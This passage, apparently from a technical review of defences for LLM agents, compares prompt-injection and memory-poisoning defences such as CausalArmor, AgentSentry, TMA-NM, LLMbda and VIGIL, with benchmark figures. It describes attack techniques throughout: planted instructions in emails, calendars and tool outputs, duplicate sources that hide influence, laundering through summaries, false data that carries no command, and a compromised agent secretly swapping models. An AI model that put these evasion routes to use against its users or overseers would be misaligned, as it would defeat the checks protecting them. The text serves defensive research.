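Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the cost by testing only privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. For each one, the system removes the user's request, then each tool result in turn, and measures how much less likely the action becomes. If *C* is the full context, *Y* the proposed action and *X* the item removed, the influence of *X* is

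Δ_X = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

The system then divides this by the length of the action's text.

Suppose an agent proposes a payment with probability 0.80. Without the user's request, the probability would be 0.70, and without one email it would be 0.02. Before the adjustment for length, the request's influence is log(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.13 and the email's is log(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.7. CausalArmor flags any tool result whose influence exceeds that of the user's request, and a tolerance setting can make the rule stricter.

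When CausalArmor flags a tool result, a language model removes the instructions from it. CausalArmor also deletes the agent's later reasoning, which might repeat the attacker's goal, and the agent chooses its action again. Averaged over the tests, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time when the reasoning was deleted and 1.75% when it was kept. In a harder test, where an attacking model could read the conversation and adapt, CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and tasks took 38% longer.

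A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates all the probabilities in one batch, so an ordinary privileged action needs no extra call to the main model. This works only if the two models respond to the context similarly. Kim and colleagues found that models with at least 12 billion parameters worked well as stand-ins, while smaller ones missed more attacks. They advise companies to keep the stand-in's identity secret, because an attacker could practise on a copy of it.

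### AgentSentry removes suspect passages and continues

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs its test whenever a tool returns something. It first replaces the user's request with a standard question about whether any of the tool content is meant to control the agent. The model quotes the passages responsible and states what they would make it do. Ordinary code then removes those passages. AgentSentry is a different system from Agent-Sentry, which uses a classifier to score tool calls.

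AgentSentry compares four versions of the step, pairing either the user's request or the standard question with either the original or the cleaned tool content. The main comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the content. If removing the suspect passages eliminates both the agent's proposed action and the action those passages called for, AgentSentry treats the agent as hijacked. It also looks for a gradual shift over the last three tool results and for an action that an earlier passage called for.

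In one test, the user asked an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained a planted instruction to forward the user's email.

| Tool result | Agent's next action | After cleaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Look up a contact | Unchanged | Allow |
| Second | Create the lunch event | Unchanged | Allow |
| Third | Read unread email | Disappears | Withhold and choose again |

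The question had exposed the planted instruction from the start, but AgentSentry didn't intervene until that instruction affected what the agent was about to do. The agent then finished the lunch task using the cleaned content. In a set of office tasks under attack, the full system completed 92% of the user's tasks, while a version that stopped at each alarm instead of continuing completed 55%.

None of 949 attacks succeeded against any of three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max). On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-Max, the average number of model calls rose from 4.5 to 8.0 and the time from 17 to 38 seconds.

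Zhang and colleagues also tested the other two systems. The table gives the range across the three models for the standard tests. The last column covers 96 longer tasks, in which up to 24 steps separated the planted text from its effect.

| System | Attack success | Ordinary tasks interrupted | Successful attacks in longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 45–66% | 37 of 96 |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 21–26% | 71 of 96 |
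| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% | 11 of 96 |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse here than in their own papers. The models and attacks differed, and He and colleagues had left out 62 attack cases that they considered outside AttriGuard's purpose. Researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than a rival's. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain. The result on longer tasks is more useful, because attackers' success rate against even AgentSentry rose from zero to 11% in its designers' own test.

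### Random variation and duplicate sources

A model may give different answers to the same input, so a tool call can disappear on a second run by chance. He et al. set their models to be as repeatable as possible and still saw some variation. Llama 3.3 completed about 20% fewer ordinary travel tasks with AttriGuard, probably because those tasks needed up to 18 tool calls and each had to pass the check.

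If the check wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 18 calls is about 30%. Running the check three times per call and taking the majority verdict would cut this to about 2%, but would take three times as much computation. AgentSentry's reported tests ran each version only once.

Any test that removes one item at a time can miss the influence of duplicate sources. Suppose two emails demand the same payment. Removing either one lowers the probability of paying only from 0.80 to 0.79, because the other remains. Each has an influence of about 0.01, well below the user's 0.13, so CausalArmor's default rule would flag neither. Removing both would lower the probability to 0.02. An attacker who can plant several items that agree, as in Louck's manufactured corroboration, could therefore hide their influence from the test. Kim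 and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, in which an attacker spreads the influence over several passages.

NeuroTaint's causal test also removes one source at a time, so it should miss the same cases when no text survives to match. AttriGuard should catch them because it weakens all the tool outputs together. AgentSentry removes all the suspect passages together, but it would miss a duplicate that the model failed to quote.

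### Data that should change the decision

Much of what an agent reads is supposed to influence it. If a user asks for the cheapest hotel, the agent should use the price list to choose which one to book. A test that removed the list would correctly find a strong influence, even though nothing was wrong with the booking. NeuroTaint can report that the list led to the booking, but a person or another model still has to decide whether that influence was acceptable.

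AttriGuard and AgentSentry avoid many of these false alarms by removing commands and keeping facts. This fails when the user has let the text decide what the agent should do. If the user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that anyone can edit, an attacker can add an item, and the agent will carry it out even if the wording is neutral. AttriGuard excludes such cases from its scope.

Other evidence can help with uncertain cases. *SIEVE* (2025) combines a causal score with the data's provenance, its relevance to the task and the risk of the action. The causal score contributed the most. Removing it raised attack success from 0.5% to 5.0% and reduced the share of work the agent completed under attack from 83% to 66%. Removing any one of the other three also let more attacks through.

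AgentSentry removes commands from the text but keeps the facts, including false ones. Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks specifically against it, 19 of which worked on an undefended agent. Two of the 19 also got past AgentSentry, and in both the attacker had supplied a false recipient as ordinary data. There was no command to remove, so the cleaned text was the same as the original and the agent's action didn't change. A false hotel price would get through in the same way. NeuroTaint could trace the booking back to that price, but it would produce the same report if the price were correct.

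## When may an untrusted result be trusted again?

An agent can reasonably act on an untrusted result once something outside the attacker's control supports it, such as two independent records or the user's approval of that exact action. A digital signature is weaker support because it shows who sent the data and that nobody altered it, but not whether the data is true.

Agents need some way to restore trust in a result because users often ask them to act on facts that only outsiders have. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a friend $50 using the bank details on the friend's website. The agent has to pass the account number from an untrusted page to the payment tool. A strict labelling rule would always block this, and a deliberate exception to the rule is called endorsement.

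In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared an agent's performance with and without endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. They built a banking agent, Randori, in LLMbda, a small programming language they created for agents, in which every value carries a label. The agent attempted 16 AgentDojo tasks three times each. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of 48 runs when its programs could endorse data and 30 when they couldn't. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26, respectively. These differences are within the margin of error, but three tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which the tool policies forbid without an endorsement.

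### Data can't vouch for itself

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) explains why the simplest way to endorse a value, asking a second model whether it looks right, is unsafe. Suppose an agent needs a particular software package and asks a second model whether a name it found online is the right one. An attacker who controls the name can write an argument for approval into it, and the second model will read that argument.

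The paper's system instead compares the value with material the attacker didn't write. This can be the user's instruction, what the planning model knew before the task began, or a short list of alternatives drawn from trusted context. The comparison can also combine the value's type with a constraint from the task. An attacker can make the comparison fail, which may stop the task, but can't get a value of their choice accepted.

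LLMbda applies the same principle to the decision to endorse. Suppose a program endorses an account number only if the email containing it also states that the number has been verified. The attacker wrote the email, so the attacker decides whether the endorsement happens. To prevent this, LLMbda tracks the label of the control context, meaning the data that determined which part of the program is running. In terms of trust levels, the rule is

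level(result) = min(level requested, level of the control context).

Here the program requests a trusted label for the account number, but the email determined which branch ran, so the context is untrusted and the endorsement has no effect. The account number stays untrusted. Endorsements also have no effect in code that a model writes after reading untrusted text. An endorsement works only when trusted data led to it, such as when the planning model wrote it into the program before the agent read anything from outside.

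An earlier endorsement can defeat this rule. If the program first endorses the email's claim of verification, the branch counts as trusted and the second endorsement takes effect. Garby and colleagues suggest giving every endorsed value an extra mark that spreads to whatever depends on that value, and stopping any program that tries to endorse something already marked.

Garby and colleagues also describe a restriction for values from a fixed list. If the list has *n* entries, one endorsement should give the attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of choice, so sorting an email into one of four categories would give at most two bits. The restriction doesn't help with an account number, which can't come from a short fixed list. Garby and colleagues have not formally proved what either restriction guarantees, but they do have a computer-checked proof that endorsing untrusted data cannot remove the protection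 on secret data.

Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. This low rate overstates the labels' effect, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, and planning before reading was generally enough to stop it. In the other pairings, attacks succeeded in two of 423 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent couldn't do the genuine task either. The user had let the file's contents determine whom to pay, and no label could show whether the file was genuine.

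With its policies on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 unattacked runs, about half as many as Randori. Randori's looser policies may explain some of that gap. For example, its rule for scheduled payments requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

### Two confirmations or the user's approval

Randori depends on its planning model to choose what to endorse. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck proposes a fixed condition instead. The system, TMA-NM, protects agents with long-term memory and works as follows:

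1. When an item enters memory, a monitor records its origin as the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. It judges this by the channel the item arrived through and ignores the text.
2. Anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted. This includes the agent's own summary and the output of a trusted tool that received the item, which closes two of Louck's three laundering channels.
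3. If an untrusted item suggested a value for a consequential action, such as a payment, the action needs confirmation of that value from at least two independent trusted sources. Otherwise, it needs a fresh authorisation from the user.
4. The monitor logs each decision. Every log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes later edits.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, different administrators and no shared data supplier. Extra copies of an untrusted claim add no support, which closes the third channel, manufactured corroboration.

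Suppose a company receives an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account, and the company's agent saves a note about it. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's €4,000 invoice, and the agent proposes the new account. The monitor first checks whether an untrusted item suggested that account. The email did, and the note inherited the email's label. The monitor then counts the confirmations.

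| Support for the new account | Confirmations that count | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The email and the agent's note | 0 | Hold |
| Three emails that agree | 0 | Hold |
| The company's supplier register | 1 | Hold |
| The register and another service from the same provider | 1 | Hold |
| The register and a confirmation from the bank | 2 | Pay |
| The user's authorisation of this payment | Not needed | Pay once |

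The monitor asks the user about any payment it holds. The user's authorisation covers one payment of €4,000 to that account. If the agent then changes the account or the amount, the authorisation no longer applies.

*PerMIT* (2026), another defence for agent memory, uses broader approvals. The user confirms a value for use with a particular tool, and the system stores the confirmation for as long as it keeps its copy of the value. The user wouldn't have to confirm an account again for a second payment to it. This saves effort, but one mistaken approval can affect many payments.

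### What the theorems cover

Louck proves three theorems about a small formal model of an agent's memory. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. A program called a model checker examined every state the model could reach. In plain words, the theorems are:

- A defence that judges an item by its text, or by links inferred from its text, can fail. The checker found a sequence in which an attacker's item enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the paraphrase causes an action.
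- If the system doesn't record an item's origin when the item enters memory, an untrusted item can cause an action.
- TMA-NM's rule prevents this in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

The third theorem follows largely from the model's design, which allows an action only when the security condition holds. The check mainly shows that no sequence of writing, paraphrasing and confirming can get around that condition. Louck extends the result to any number of items and sessions, but this extension is only partly machine-checked and relies on an argument by hand for the rest. The theorems also assume that every origin label is correct.

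### The benchmark and its rivals

Louck included TMA-NM in the eight-model test described earlier, where 68% of laundered attacks succeeded with no defence. Two of the three existing kinds of defence did not lower that rate, and the third lowered it to 47%. No laundered attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 attempts through each laundering channel. TMA-NM also approved every legitimate action that had the necessary confirmations and sent the rest to the user.

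Other tests gave similar results. Louck reproduced four attacks from other papers. They succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 attempts against TMA-NM. With Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded half the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM.

A further test removed one part of the system at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. Without the confirmation rule, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. The labels therefore provide the security, and confirmations let the agent use outside information.

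The comparison with existing defences is less convincing, because Louck built simplified versions of them. The version representing CaMeL and FIDES treated everything in memory as clean, so it stopped none of the attacks. This result doesn't show how either system would perform if it kept its labels between sessions.

### When the confirmers are compromised

Louck also tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources. Attacks failed when the attacker controlled one source, but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations stopped these attacks.

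When the two compromised sources shared a provider, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that only counted sources, and never against TMA-NM, which counted the pair as one. But TMA-NM can do this only if somebody has recorded that the sources are connected. Two registers that copy from the same database would still count as two confirmations if nobody had recorded the link, like the two price services with one supplier discussed earlier.

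A bigger weakness is that the rule requires confirmation only for values suggested by untrusted items. Suppose the supplier register itself contains a false account number, and no email or note mentions it. The monitor's first check finds no untrusted item behind the number, so the payment goes ahead based on a single source. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk. A company could reduce that risk by requiring two confirmations for every change of bank details, wherever the change came from.

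Louck did not measure how often two independent sources exist for ordinary business decisions. Where such sources are rare, TMA-NM will mostly ask the user, and its safety will depend on how carefully the user reads each request.

### What a signed response proves

A system often decides that a source is trustworthy by checking a digital signature. Chinaei gives a signed API response as an example of a trusted tool output. The API computes a short fingerprint of the response text and signs it with a private key. The harness computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If an intermediary has changed even one character, the check fails.

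A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. If a hotel API signs a wrong price, the signature is still valid.

*AEX* (2026) proposes signing the responses of language model APIs and tying each response to the request that produced it, so that an intermediary can't pass off the answer to one question as the answer to another. If other services edit the response on its way to the agent, the record can include a signed account of each change. The paper states that none of this proves that the response is true, that the provider used a particular model, or that the provider added no hidden instructions.

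A valid signature also doesn't show that information is current. A genuine price from last month still has a valid signature, so the harness must also check when the API signed the response or which request it answers. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP requires neither authentication nor a freshness check for the manifests that govern tool use. Connecting a tool through MCP therefore doesn't, alone, justify TMA-NM's assumption that origin labels are correct.

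Signing everything an agent produces can contribute to laundering, because a later step may treat the signature as a sign of quality. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) tries to prevent this. It signs a receipt for each tool call, which records the tool, its arguments, a fingerprint of the output, and whether the call succeeded. Its public interface provides no way to sign a model's own prose or untrusted tool text. A receipt shows that a tool returned a certain output, but the harness must still determine whether to trust that output.

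### A chain with one unverifiable step

A signature also doesn't show how an agent produced its answer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a compromised agent that holds a valid certificate, secretly runs a different model from the one it declared, and signs the result, which passes every signature check. A verifier can detect the switch through replay, which means running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the two outputs.

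Replay is harder to rely on when several agents work in sequence. Suppose agent A searches for hotels, B extracts the prices, C ranks the hotels, and D writes the booking request. If nobody can verify B's step, replaying C and D shows only that they correctly processed what they received. B might have invented the prices. Zhou proves that, in general, one unverifiable agent breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it, even if a verifier can replay each later agent perfectly. A missing record has the same effect, because the verifier lacks the input needed for replay.

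Replay is also imprecise because a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Zhou gave nine models the same prompts ten times at their most repeatable setting. On average, 98.7% of characters matched between runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 16.9% matched for Kimi K2.5. The average match between different models was 11.4%, so a poor match from Kimi is weak evidence that someone has swapped the model. Zhou recommends using the more repeatable models in the middle of a chain, where a failure affects more steps.

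Repeated tests can limit how much a substitute model differs from the declared one. If it passes *n* randomly chosen replays, then with 99% confidence the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

After 50 successful replays, the limit is 8.8%, assuming the test prompts resemble those in real use. An attacker's model that misbehaves only on one rare kind of request could still pass the replays.

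Zhou suggests a checkpoint to restore verification after a step that can't be replayed. A person could review the result, the system could run the step twice, or special hardware could certify which program ran. Asking the hotel can confirm the price more directly, whatever happened inside the chain. Conversely, if the hotel API returned a false price at the start, all four agents could pass every replay and still book the wrong room.

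### Checking the action before committing to it

Other systems examine the proposed action and leave the data's label alone. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, call their approach "verify before commit". It is aimed mainly at malicious tools, which can plant instructions in their descriptions, results and error messages. VIGIL has five parts:

1. An intent anchor reads only the user's request. It produces a rough plan and a list of limits, for example that a travel task may pay merchants but not private individuals.
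2. A sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and false urgency, and keeps the factual content.
3. A reasoner proposes several possible next steps without carrying them out.
4. A verifier checks whether each proposal respects the limits, then whether it is a necessary step towards what the user wanted. A proposal must pass both checks.
5. A memory stores approved sequences of steps for reuse. If a proposal fails, the agent goes back and tries another.

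This makes VIGIL more flexible than CaMeL, which fixes its plan before any results arrive. If one tool returns a fake error, VIGIL can look for another way to finish the task.

Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on their own benchmark, SIREN. It contains 959 attacks by malicious tools and 949 attacks through ordinary data, adapted from AgentDojo. The agents could choose from 496 tools, many with similar functions.

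| | Qwen3-max, no defence | Qwen3-max, VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool attacks that succeeded | 74% | 8% | 59% | 12% |
| Data attacks that succeeded | 39% | 0.3% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Tasks completed safely during tool attacks | 16% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 80% | 74% | 65% | 41% |

VIGIL stopped most attacks, but the agents still failed most tasks when a malicious tool was present. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also blocked a lot of legitimate work. CaMeL stopped every data attack, but tool attacks succeeded 25% of the time with Qwen3-max and 28% with Gemini. CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions, so a malicious description can influence the plan from the start.

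Attacks that planted instructions in a tool's normal results never succeeded against VIGIL, and those that planted them in error messages succeeded only about 3% of the time. The most successful attacks, which described a malicious tool as a more convenient version of an ordinary one, worked 24% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini. A plausible reason is that such a description makes a false claim about what the tool does and contains no command for the sanitiser to remove, while the verifier has no independent evidence about the tool.

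The verifier made the largest difference to security. Without it, tool attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 45% of the time. The verifier is a language model that relies on the user's request to determine what should happen. This works well when the request contains enough information to judge the action. If the user asked for a hotel search, a transfer to a private individual is clearly out of place. But if the user asked the agent to pay a supplier's invoice, a payment to a false account number looks the same as a payment to the real one. The verifier needs something like the supplier register to confirm the account.

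An action that fits the request can still leak data. Qu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Both steps match the request, but the report can include sensitive data that the agent read along the way. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that VIGIL's fixed constraints make it poorly suited to open-ended tasks, where the agent learns what it needs to do only as it reads.
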